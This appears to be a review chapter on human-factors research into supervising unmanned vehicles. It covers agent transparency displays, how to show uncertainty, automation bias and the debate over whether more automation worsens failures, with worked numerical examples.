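Alerts and status displays mostly show what has already happened. A supervisor who has to approve a plan also needs to see what the vehicles will do next, why the software chose those actions and what could go wrong. Software usually draws up the plan because automated planners find paths and allocate resources faster than people can when many factors change under time pressure (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2014, *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*). The supervisor has to judge the plan in much less time than it would take to make one.

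### The planning cycle

Suppose a small boat stops answering its radio outside a harbour. The supervisor asks for a search around its last position within 25 minutes and forbids flights over a nearby village. The software finds two vehicles that could go, a drone and an unmanned boat, and recommends the drone. The supervisor compares the two and either approves one or changes the request. If the weather then gets worse, the software proposes a revised plan and the supervisor has to decide again.

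The supervisor first needs to see how the software interpreted the order. "Within 25 minutes" could mean that a vehicle must arrive by then or that it must finish searching by then. The software may also apply limits that the supervisor never mentioned, such as a minimum battery reserve. A supervisor who doesn't know about the reserve can't decide whether an emergency justifies using it.

Some systems let the supervisor start from a "play", a template for a common manoeuvre. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes IMPACT, a US military project in which the supervisor calls a play with a short command, often spoken, or the software suggests one. A play saves time by filling in details that the supervisor leaves out. These details are assumptions, so the display should list them where the supervisor can correct them. For example, a search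 play written for clear weather might set a height from which the camera would show nothing in fog.

The proposal should show the vehicle, its route, the expected times and the assumptions behind them. It should also look different from an order a vehicle is already following. In one prototype that Chen and colleagues mention, possible routes appear as dashed lines on the map and become solid when the operator confirms the plan.

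To compare options, the supervisor needs to know which ones the software rejected and why. A second drone might be idle and closer to the missing boat, but excluded because the flight would take its battery 2 per cent below the reserve. If the display leaves this out, the supervisor may think the software overlooked the drone, and won't learn that relaxing the battery limit slightly would make it available. The comparison should also show how each option would affect other tasks. Sending the first drone interrupts a survey, while sending the unmanned boat leaves the harbour entrance unwatched for 45 minutes.

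Before approving a plan, the supervisor should be able to change an assumption and see the result. Chen and colleagues call this a "what if" mode. They also recommend letting operators commit resources in stages. The drone can turn back during its ten-minute flight to the search area, so the supervisor could launch it at once and keep checking the plan while it flies.

When the software revises a plan, the display should highlight the changes and the event that caused them. For example, Chen and colleagues suggest that if contact with a vehicle drops, the display should mark where that happened, where the vehicle was going, its fallback route and where it will go once contact returns.

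Revisions also take time to review. If the software proposes a new plan every two minutes and each takes 40 seconds to check, the supervisor spends a third of the time checking plans. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2013) examined how more frequent replanning affected operators' performance and workload. Designers could suppress small revisions, but the software should then compare each revision with the plan that the supervisor last approved. If it instead compared each revision with the previous version and reported only changes of more than three minutes, five successive delays of two minutes would make the plan ten minutes late without any report.

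### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is how much a display shows about what an autonomous system is doing, why, what outcomes it predicts and how uncertain those predictions are. Chen and colleagues' situation awareness-based agent transparency model divides this information into three levels. The "agent" is the software that recommends or carries out a plan. Level 1 covers its current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers predicted outcomes, the chance of success and the uncertainty of those predictions.

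For the missing boat, the three levels might contain the following information:

| Level | Drone (recommended) | Unmanned boat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action | Fly 12 km to the area and search it | Sail 6 km to the area and search it |
| 2. Reasons and constraints | Travels at 20 m/s; fog would slow its camera search; must leave a survey | Travels at 8 m/s; its radar works in fog; must leave the harbour entrance |
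| 3. Outcome and uncertainty | Arrives after 10 minutes; finishes after 16 if the fog lifts (60% chance) or 28 if it stays | Arrives after 12.5 minutes; finishes after 21.5 to 23.5 |

A supervisor who sees only the first level knows what the software recommends but has little basis for disagreeing. The second level adds that the drone is faster and that fog could be a problem, and the third shows how serious the problem is. The drone's average finishing time is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 28 = 20.8 minutes, compared with about 22.5 for the boat, so software that minimises average time will recommend the drone. But the drone has a 40 per cent chance of missing the 25-minute deadline, which the boat should meet. The recommendation is correct for minimising average time, but the supervisor may care more about meeting the deadline.

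The 60 per cent figure summarises a weather forecast. The supervisor should be able to see how old the forecast is and, if it is two hours old, may want a current picture from a vehicle already near the search area. One image of the fog could be enough to make the choice, while the drone's engine readings and full navigation record would not help.

Unlike the levels of situation awareness that inspired them, the three levels of transparency don't have to build on each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Similarly, the German cockpit display described earlier always shows the mission's expected chance of success but hides details of the aircraft's parts. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science organisation, pointed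 out that nobody had tested this shortcut. In the harbour example, the shortcut would work only as long as the 60 per cent prediction was right, because the supervisor wouldn't know that it depended on fog.

Bhaskara also describes an earlier model by Lyons, which puts more emphasis on how the software reaches its conclusions. For example, a person who knows that the software combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors can take over if someone has tampered with the sensors. The sources of a plan can be harder to trace when several programs contribute to it. *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management* describes US Army research on two arrangements, one in which a person controls several vehicles through a single agent and another in which separate agents manage the vehicles and the planning. In the second arrangement, the planning agent may build an otherwise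 sound plan on an incorrect report from the vehicle-management agent that a boat is available, so the display should show which program supplied each piece of information.

Chen and colleagues judge a transparent display by whether it helps people accept more of the agent's good recommendations and reject more of its bad ones. Such a display shouldn't always increase trust, because a person who learns that an agent is unreliable ought to trust it less.

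### A choice between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model in a simulation. Each participant managed two drones, two ground vehicles and two boats. For every mission, an agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a backup, and the participant chose between them. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. In three of every eight, plan A was the wrong choice because of information the agent didn't have, such as a message about the commander's intent or a new intelligence report.

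The simplest display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed, sensor coverage and suitability, in text and in a wheel-shaped graphic. The third added uncertainty, with faded graphics and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

The first two columns of results below come from Bhaskara's review. The other two are calculated from those, given that the agent was right in five out of eight missions.

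| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected | All recommendations accepted | Correct choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 63% | 86% |

Showing reasons helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones. Showing uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad plans, and its two-point effect on good plans wasn't significant. Bhaskara concludes that the uncertainty information encouraged people to question the agent when it was wrong.

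In the experiment, people accepted roughly the same share of recommendations with all three displays but were better at choosing which to accept with the more detailed ones. This suggests that their judgement improved, because greater caution would have made them reject more good plans as well as more bad ones. For example, if someone with the simplest display rejected a fifth of the plans they would previously have accepted, they would reject 64 per cent of the bad plans instead of 55, but accept only 61 per cent of the good ones instead of 76. Their correct choices would fall from 68 to 62 per cent.

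Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or workload from the added information. Participants considered the agent's decisions more trustworthy with the fullest display than with the simplest, although the agent was wrong equally often with both. By Chen and colleagues' standard, the extra trust isn't a benefit in itself, but it did no harm here because participants also became better at rejecting bad plans.

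Participants each saw only three bad recommendations with each display, so the 14-point gain from showing uncertainty means that they rejected an average of about 0.4 more of the three.

A more serious limitation is that the agent's supporting information was always accurate, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a persuasive explanation supports a wrong plan. A display might state correctly that the drone is the fastest vehicle, has enough battery and carries a good camera, and the supervisor might approve it without thinking about the fog. An explanation can also contain a mistake, such as an old position for the missing boat. To test for this, researchers would need to check whether people accept wrong plans more often when they come with convincing reasons than when they come with none.

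### Separating predictions from uncertainty

Mercado and colleagues' third display combined uncertainty with other information about the future, so it was unclear which of them helped. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues separated the two in a follow-up study, publishing early results in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) and a fuller account in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). Participants defended a simulated base with a mixed group of vehicles and again chose between two plans.

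This time the simplest display already included the agent's reasons. The second added predictions, such as which vehicle would arrive first. The third also listed uncertainties and the assumptions the agent had made to deal with them. For example, it showed that a search for a man might take an unpredictable amount of time and that the agent had assumed he would be found quickly.

People accepted more good recommendations and rejected more bad ones with the fullest display, which included uncertainty, than with reasons alone. Their workload didn't differ significantly, but they took longer to decide. They trusted the agent's analysis most when they saw its uncertainty, but trusted its suggestions most when they saw predictions without uncertainty. They made their best decisions with the uncertainty display but found it the hardest to use, so users' ratings would have been a poor guide to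 choosing a display.

The statement about finding the man quickly probably helped because people could compare it with what they knew. Someone who has just received a report that the man is hiding can see that the agent's assumption is wrong, which a figure such as "70 per cent confident" wouldn't reveal. The experiment didn't test assumptions separately from the other uncertainty information, so it can't confirm this explanation.

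The extra reading time matters more when a supervisor has many plans to review. At four words a second, a 40-word explanation takes about ten seconds to read. That delay is small for one decision about a missing boat, but a supervisor who reviews 30 plans an hour would spend five minutes of each hour reading explanations, and might miss something else during that time.

### When more information doesn't help

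Bhaskara describes a convoy experiment by Wright and others that shows how a small addition to a display can cancel a benefit. Participants guided crewed and unmanned vehicles through a simulated city, answered messages and looked for threats while an agent recommended changes of route. The simplest display gave only the recommendation, the second added a reason, such as "Dense Fog", and the third also gave the time of the report, such as "1 [h]".

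People accepted fewer bad recommendations when the display included the agent's reason than when it didn't, but adding the time of the report removed that benefit. They rejected about the same number of good recommendations with each display. They trusted the agent least when the display gave only the reason, which was also when they were least likely to accept its mistakes.

This result seems to contradict the case for showing how old data are, but the convoy display gave the age without explaining what it meant for the plan. An hour after a fog report, the fog could have cleared or spread across the alternative route. A message such as "Fog report is one hour old; fog may have cleared" would at least show the supervisor what to check. The experiment did not test such a message, so any extra line might also have distracted people.

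More information didn't reliably improve situation awareness either. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) asked 45 college students to monitor a simulated ground robot that accompanies soldiers. One group saw only the robot's status, a second also saw hazards and helpful terrain features, and a third saw all of this plus predictions and uncertainty. The groups didn't differ significantly in workload or in how well they answered questions about the situation. But with about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

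In a later study of the same kind of robot, by Selkowitz and others, people understood and anticipated the robot's behaviour better when they saw predictions as well as reasons, according to Bhaskara. When the display also showed uncertainty, their scores no longer differed significantly from those with the simpler displays. Bhaskara counts this as the only study in the review that measured situation awareness. The review doesn't include Boyce and colleagues' experiment, which had found no benefit a year earlier. The evidence for better awareness is therefore weaker than the review suggests.

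### Showing the calculation

Explanations can also do some of the supervisor's work. *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adapted a task from Bhaskara, Loft and others (2021) in which software helps a person choose unmanned vehicles for search missions. In the 2023 version, the software scored each vehicle on its time to reach the search area, search time and fuel consumption, then combined the scores and recommended two vehicles. Participants received late information that might make no difference, change a vehicle's score, or change which vehicle ranked first.

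A supervisor who sees only how the vehicles rank can't tell whether new information is important enough to change the order. Suppose travel time counts for 50 per cent of the total score, search time for 30 per cent and fuel for 20 per cent. Vehicle A scores 80, 70 and 60 on the three measures, for a total of 73, and vehicle B scores 70, 75 and 65, for a total of 70.5. If a headwind lowers A's travel time score from 80 to 74, its total falls to 70 and B becomes the better choice. A supervisor who knows the original margin was only 2.5 points has a reason to check the wind.

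In one experiment, 22 undergraduates used this software and a second agent that monitored whether a vessel was keeping to its course. The less transparent version of the software only ranked its recommendations, while the more transparent version also showed how it had calculated two of the scores. The less transparent version of the second agent only flagged abnormal readings, while the other also analysed them to help with the diagnosis.

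| Average result | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 75% | 82% |
| Workload rating | 42.1 | 36.4 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 17.5 | 22.6 |

Accuracy improved by about one correct response in 16 tasks. Participants had the formulas for the scores in both versions, so the more transparent software may have helped mainly by saving them the arithmetic. That would also explain why workload fell here but not in the two-plan experiments. Saving arithmetic is a real benefit, but the result doesn't show that people became better at recognising flawed reasoning.

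The five-point rise in awareness scores is harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues used the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which mixes awareness with workload. Some of the rise could reflect an easier task.

### How to display uncertainty

Chen and colleagues found no agreement on the best way to show uncertainty but drew some general principles from earlier research. They recommend considering ranges or confidence limits instead of single probabilities, and graphics instead of numbers when people have to compare uncertainties. They also advise training users, because people tend to misjudge very high and very low probabilities.

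A bar on a timeline might show the range of times when the drone could arrive. But its search will be either short or long, depending on the fog. A bar from 16 to 28 minutes would make 22 minutes look like the most likely search time, although it is nearly impossible. Two marks, labelled "fog lifts" and "fog stays", would be more accurate and would show the supervisor what to watch.

The way a probability is expressed can change how important it looks. Raising a plan's chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent cuts the expected failures from five in 100 to one, but the percentages make the improvement look small. In odds, the same change is from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend describing military outcomes by the chance of success, because people take greater risks when a choice is framed as a loss. But a high chance of success may draw attention away from a rare disaster. A display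 can give both outcomes, as in "on time in 60 cases out of 100, late in 40", although studies disagree on whether such counts help people reason better than percentages.

More detail about uncertainty isn't always useful. Chen and colleagues describe an air traffic experiment by Bass and others in which people judged better when the display showed the range of variation around an automated estimate than when it gave only a single probability. Adding the aircraft's projected path didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Rovira and others coloured each source behind a scheduling recommendation green, yellow or red according to its reliability. Under heavy demands, performance fell less among people who saw these colours than among people who used the recommendation without them.

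Colours and fading also need consistent meanings. In Mercado and colleagues' display, a faded vehicle icon means that something about the vehicle is uncertain, but in Kilgore and Voshell's design it means that the vehicle's sensors suit the task poorly. Someone who moved from one system to the other could reject a suitable drone whose arrival time was merely uncertain, or send an unsuitable one, believing that better data would solve the problem.

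In some newer experiments on managing unmanned vehicles, the software rates its confidence in each recommendation, which can help a supervisor decide which ones to check. Suppose the software makes 200 recommendations and rates its confidence as high for 100 of them. If 5 of those 100 are wrong, along with 35 of the other 100, a supervisor who checks only the lower-confidence recommendations will examine 35 of the 40 mistakes.

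That works only if the software's confidence reflects the real risk of error. An agent that never received the commander's latest message can't lower its confidence to account for it. Missing information of this kind caused the bad recommendations in Mercado and colleagues' experiment. A confidence rating should therefore come with a list of the information the software used and the time it last received new information, so that the supervisor can spot what it lacks.

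### Which benefits recur

Bhaskara's review of five studies found that showing the agent's reasons generally improved performance. Adding further information helped in some experiments and made performance worse in others. Workload didn't change in the studies that measured it, and decisions took longer in only one. The results for trust and usability were inconsistent. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) summarised their own research programme more favourably in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, reporting that performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent and that people found transparent agents more trustworthy. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which summarises two studies based on the model, adds that trust stopped rising once the display included uncertainty.

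Later reviews also disagree. A 2020 review by Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, cited by Xu and colleagues, concluded that the relationship between transparency and performance was still uncertain. Other reviews and meta-analyses from 2020 to 2023 linked transparency to more accurate use of automation, but not to slower decisions or higher perceived workload. The reviews disagree partly because researchers use "transparency" for different kinds of added information, including a reason, a forecast, a calculation and the time of a report. Showing the agent's reasons has the most consistent support. The evidence for showing uncertainty comes mainly from the two experiments in which people chose between plans.

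Those experiments are also short. A student who sees eight recommendations on a new display may read every explanation carefully, while a supervisor who has seen a thousand may skip them. But a trained supervisor is also more likely to notice when an explanation ignores fog or a strong current.

Studies that can distinguish better judgement from greater caution suggest that showing people more about a plan improves their judgement. Mercado and colleagues' participants accepted more good plans and rejected more bad ones. Wright's participants accepted fewer bad plans when they saw a reason, and did not reject more good ones. However, Mercado's agent was wrong in 37.5 per cent of missions, and few commanders would use a planner that failed so often.

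Suppose a better planner is wrong in only 5 per cent of cases, and people reject its good and bad plans at the same rates as with Mercado's fullest display. Out of 1,000 plans, they would reject about 40 of the 50 bad ones, but also about 105 of the 950 good ones. They would be right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for someone who accepted every plan. Checking would still be worthwhile if following a bad plan did more than about 2.6 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is likely if a bad plan could lose a vehicle or leave a missing crew undiscovered, but not if it only makes a survey finish a few minutes late.

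## How reliance on summaries weakens checking and awareness

A supervisor on duty may receive hundreds of labels, status colours and recommendations in a shift, nearly all of them correct. Automation bias means following such a cue without adequately checking it against other information. Like the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who only watch automation are slow to take over, the term describes a failure without explaining it. A supervisor can come to miss an error in at least four ways:

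- The supervisor stops looking at the underlying data. After a month of green icons, someone in charge of four submersibles no longer opens their navigation pages, and doesn't find out that one vehicle has gone an hour without a position fix.
- The supervisor looks at the data without taking them in. They open the sonar picture behind a "possible mine" marker, see the bright patch they expected and overlook a shadow that is far too ragged for a cylinder.
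- The supervisor attends to what the software has marked and misses the rest. Boxes surround the trucks in a drone's video, and the supervisor moves from box to box without noticing a man lying beside the road.
- The supervisor loses the practice needed to interpret the data. After a year of approving labels, they study a sonar picture carefully but can't tell a cylinder from a boulder.

A quicker way to open the sonar picture would help supervisors who have stopped looking at it, but not those who can no longer interpret it. To choose a remedy, designers need experiments that record what participants looked at and how they interpreted it, as well as whether they decided correctly.

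### Data that nobody opens

The psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin have measured checking directly. Their participants supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system while software diagnoses its faults and recommends repairs. Participants see the readings that would confirm or contradict a diagnosis only if they request them, so the researchers can compare each person's requests with those a complete check requires. This evidence applies to unmanned vehicles only by analogy, but a supervisor with a sonar marker faces much the same choice between accepting a conclusion and opening the data.

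Bahner, Hüper and Manzey ran one of these experiments with 24 people in 2008. Participants generally checked too little. Those who accepted a false diagnosis checked especially poorly, though some people who skipped checks avoided the mistake. The group that had seen occasional wrong diagnoses during training checked more than the others, but still didn't check everything.

Chen and colleagues describe another experiment by Manzey and others from the same year, in which participants also had to respond to messages. The software improved their performance on both tasks, but about half of them followed a wrong diagnosis.

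Skipping some checks can be sensible, and is a fault only when the supervisor checks less than the risk justifies. If one summary in 200 is wrong and a careful look reveals 80 per cent of the errors, a supervisor has to make 250 checks, on average, to catch one. At ten seconds each, that takes about 42 minutes. The time is well spent if the error would send a ship over a mine, but not if it would only misfile a survey photograph.

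Experience is a poor guide to that risk. If one summary in 200 contains an error, about 61 per cent of supervisors would see no errors in 100 summaries, and could not tell from those whether the software was perfect. A supervisor who then opens the data behind only one summary in ten will discover an error about once in 2,500 summaries, so the software will look more reliable partly because the supervisor checks it less.

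### Looking without taking in

A supervisor who opens the data may still not judge it independently. In 2012, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch reported two more experiments with the life-support simulation and found three ways people came to accept a wrong diagnosis. Some checked only part of the evidence. Others saw readings that contradicted the software and discounted them. A third group looked at the contradictory readings but apparently didn't register what they meant. People in this last group would appear careful in a log that recorded only which pages they had opened.

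*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) offers an explanation for this kind of inattention. Participants made navigation decisions for a car with help from an expert system, software that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. The researchers varied how much of the decision each person controlled, then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. People who had used the expert system could still report the basic facts about as well as those who had worked manually, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the decision.

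Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who plans a submersible's route has to compare the current with the vehicle's speed to choose a heading, while someone who approves a finished route may read both numbers but doesn't need to connect them. If the automated planner fails, the approver has to do that reasoning from the beginning. The experiment used a car and a short task, so it supports this explanation but doesn't show how large the effect would be for a trained supervisor with several vehicles.

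### What a marker draws attention away from

In the best-known experiment on marked targets, reported in *Display Signaling in Augmented Reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001), 16 military personnel piloted a simulated drone and searched the terrain for camouflaged targets. Software marked some of the targets, and its cues were correct either every time or 75 per cent of the time. The terrain appeared at two levels of realism.

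Cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. In her doctoral thesis, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) reported that people noticed an unexpected target that appeared with a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable. They had presumably learned to keep searching after the software pointed something out.

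That is no reason to make cues worse, because less reliable cues also help less with the targets they mark. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on what the unmarked objects are. Suppose a video shows 40 trucks and four other objects that matter. If boxes around the trucks raise the share of trucks people find from 70 to 90 per cent, but lower the share of other objects they find from 50 to 25 per cent, the supervisor finds eight more trucks and misses one more of the other objects. That is a good result if the crew is counting traffic, but a terrible one if the missed object is a child near the aiming point.

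Steering the vehicle may not remove the problem. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), half of the 16 participants navigated through the terrain themselves. Yeh's thesis found that neither navigating nor a more realistic picture directly changed how much people trusted the display. If so, an operator who becomes a supervisor would already have the same weakness.

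In a more recent study, *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden and colleagues, 2023), 56 people searched with the help of cues from a headset that overlays symbols on the wearer's view. The cues were occasionally wrong. As the title suggests, they helped people search but could be too persuasive. The participants were not supervising vehicles, so the study is about attention to markers in general.

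A "show raw data" button on each marker can't correct the failure these experiments examine, because a supervisor who opens the video behind every marker will check each marked truck again but may still never look at the unmarked roadside.

### Practice that supervisors lose or never get

Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) summarise a NATO group's work on unmanned military vehicles in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*. They warn that increasingly complex automation separates operators almost completely from the underlying process and, in the long term, leads to an "erosion of competence". Operators who rely almost entirely on the automation may then become overloaded as soon as anything abnormal happens.

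Relying on summaries may weaken operators' skills by giving them less practice. A sonar operator who interprets 200 contacts a week sees 10,000 in a 50-week year. If software handles the routine ones and passes on only the five most doubtful each week, the operator sees 250 a year. Those 250 also include few ordinary mines or boulders, so the operator may lose the sense of what is normal that helps in recognizing an unusual contact.

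There is little direct evidence that relying on automation erodes manual skill. In the 2008 experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, people who had used the most automated aid performed worse when they had to return to manual work, and Manzey and his colleagues recommended medium levels of automation where manual skill has to last. But a laboratory session is too short to show a skill fading over months, and the participants may never have learned the manual task well. Never having learned the skill is the more realistic problem for a supervisor who starts the job after the software is in place. Refresher training can't restore a skill that person never had, so training with recorded sonar and video would have to build it first.

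### A wrong description and a wrong instruction

A summary can describe a situation, such as a drone "drifting north", and leave the supervisor to choose a response, or it can specify the response, such as "turn to 180 degrees". Two experiments compared these forms of help when the software was wrong, though neither involved supervising unmanned vehicles.

In a study Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder published in 2001, 27 airline pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make matters worse. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended control actions.

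The status and command displays both helped pilots when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots using them did worse than pilots with no aid, and performance dropped most with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the safer choice unless an aid is perfectly reliable.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied a simulated military targeting task in which 18 participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy. One version of the software only organised the relevant information, while three others recommended decisions to different degrees. The software was right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other.

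Reliable help made people faster. At 80 per cent reliability, wrong recommendations reduced their accuracy more than wrong information did, but at 60 per cent both kinds of error hurt performance. Whether software gives information or recommends an action therefore matters most when it is good enough for people to rely on. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to provide tools for inspecting the raw data. That is a reasonable inference, but they hadn't compared the same software with and without such a tool.

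A third experiment suggests that people stay more alert when they keep part of a decision. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots worked manually, with full automation, or with a computer that found and identified targets but left weapon release to them. They responded faster in a monitoring task when they controlled the release than when the computer did everything. Having the final decision may have given them a reason to keep following events, but their faster responses don't show that they would be better at rejecting a wrongly identified target.

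### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Results like these have led human-factors researchers to expect that more automation will improve routine performance and reduce workload, but leave people less able to cope when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. If a more automated planner saves three minutes on each routine mission but adds 60 minutes whenever it fails, it saves time overall as long as it fails in fewer than one mission in 21. At one failure in 100, the average saving is about 2.4 minutes per mission. But this average is useless if a failure can destroy the vehicle.

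The main statistical support is a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and others published in 2014. They collected 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Software counted as more automated if it took over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action instead of analysing information, or if it had more authority within one stage. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. A value of +1 means a measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means there was no consistent relation.

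| Measure | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over manually | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages are in the expected direction. But tau doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a small but statistically significant drop in performance counts as much as a large one.

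Onnasch and her colleagues suspected that the critical boundary lay between software that analyses information and software that selects actions. In the six experiments that crossed it, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. The second average appears to rest on only two experiments, both from Manzey's laboratory, because the other four didn't measure a return to manual work.

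The two experiments in the collection that had people manage several drones give the theory little support. In one, Calhoun and others found that routine performance got worse as automation increased, while situation awareness didn't change. In the other, Cummings and Mitchell found no consistent relation between automation and either measure. Neither experiment tested manual takeover, so they don't show what would have happened after a failure.

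A single scale from less to more automation may be too simple, because the effects can depend on which parts of a task the software does. In *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), 30 people worked on a changing control task with software that took over different parts of it. They recovered worse from a failure if the software had been carrying out the actions, but were more aware of the situation when it selected among the options. A supervisor may therefore have more attention for the situation when software makes some of the decisions, but still be slow to take over because it has been carrying out all the actions.

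#### The challenge from the control room

In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested the theory with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Software helped the crews carry out procedures at several degrees of automation. The theory predicted that situation awareness would fall with more automation, but it rose, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure didn't appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the theory is of little use to designers of complex systems.

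Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

Their most important objection is that the simulator tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck while the software that guided the crews kept working, but the theory predicts trouble when the software itself fails. In a drone, the first kind of failure would be an engine that overheats and is correctly reported, and the second would be software that reports an overheating engine as healthy. Good software could well help a crew respond better to a stuck valve, so the result doesn't contradict the theory. The result is still useful to a designer, because a supervisor has to deal with failing vehicles as well as failing displays.

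Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of awareness, which asked crews how important various readings were at a given moment. They argue that it partly tested general knowledge of the plant and missed the changing values that people need when something fails. Similarly, a drone supervisor can know that battery charge is critical in a headwind without knowing that vehicle 3 has only 18 per cent left.

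The other objections concern the strength of the evidence. Each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to reveal a real difference. If automation had no effect and each crew was equally likely to do better or worse, six or more of the eight would do worse about 14 per cent of the time, so even that result would be weak evidence of an effect. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, which is half of the predicted trade-off. The crews' ratings of their own out-of-the-loop problems did fit the theory, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight.

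Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. In an earlier exchange, they had made the broader argument that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple tasks can't be scaled up to predict performance in a power plant. They would instead base design principles on observations of complex work. The dispute has since turned to what should count as an automation failure.

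The nuclear experiment can't refute a prediction about failing aids, because its aid didn't fail. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis leaves open whether the effect holds for experienced crews. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.), a highly realistic study of railway signallers, also found benefits from more automation. The signallers reported less workload as automation increased, even when traffic was disrupted, and their performance varied least with the most automation. But a disrupted timetable, like a stuck valve, is a problem in the system that the software manages, so neither study shows what happens when the software itself is wrong.

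#### Newer results

*Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics*, a field study published in December 2025, found that pilots' awareness and their ability to follow the drone's track changed little as drones became more autonomous. Researchers observed certified pilots on scheduled flights between hospitals, cancer centres and test ranges in New York State. On more autonomous flights, the drones strayed less from their waypoints and used less energy for the time they flew, but they also flew more slowly and less efficiently overall.

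This is a weak null result. The study had few highly autonomous flights and few pilots, and the pilots were much alike, which the researchers suggest as one reason for the small differences. With so little data, they could mostly only compare percentages. Scheduled flights also cannot show how well people detect a false summary unless one happens to occur. The study found no sign of a large loss of awareness in routine flying, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

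Studies of partially automated cars offer more data, though only by analogy, in that a driver who looks away from the road resembles a supervisor who no longer opens the navigation page. These studies disagreed about whether drivers looked away much more when the automation was on, and their findings on workload were also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) therefore undertook a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. The disagreement is a reason not to assume that everyone who uses automation stops checking.

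### When access to raw data helps

Giving supervisors access to the data behind every summary helps them catch an error only if they open the data, the data contain evidence of the error, and they interpret that evidence correctly. If the chances of these are 50, 80 and 70 per cent, supervisors will catch 28 per cent of errors. Getting them to open the data 90 per cent of the time, perhaps with a more convenient button, would raise that to about 50 per cent. Much further improvement would require better data or better interpretation.

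Users do ask for access to the detail behind a summary. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. One listed detailed information, and the other condensed it into graphics and used an algorithm to narrow the choices. In early trials, military personnel generally said the detailed display caused too much work, while the graphical one didn't give enough detail to understand the problem fully. This favours a summary with the detail within easy reach, which also worked for the people who supervised groups of 200 simulated drones with figures in pop-up windows.

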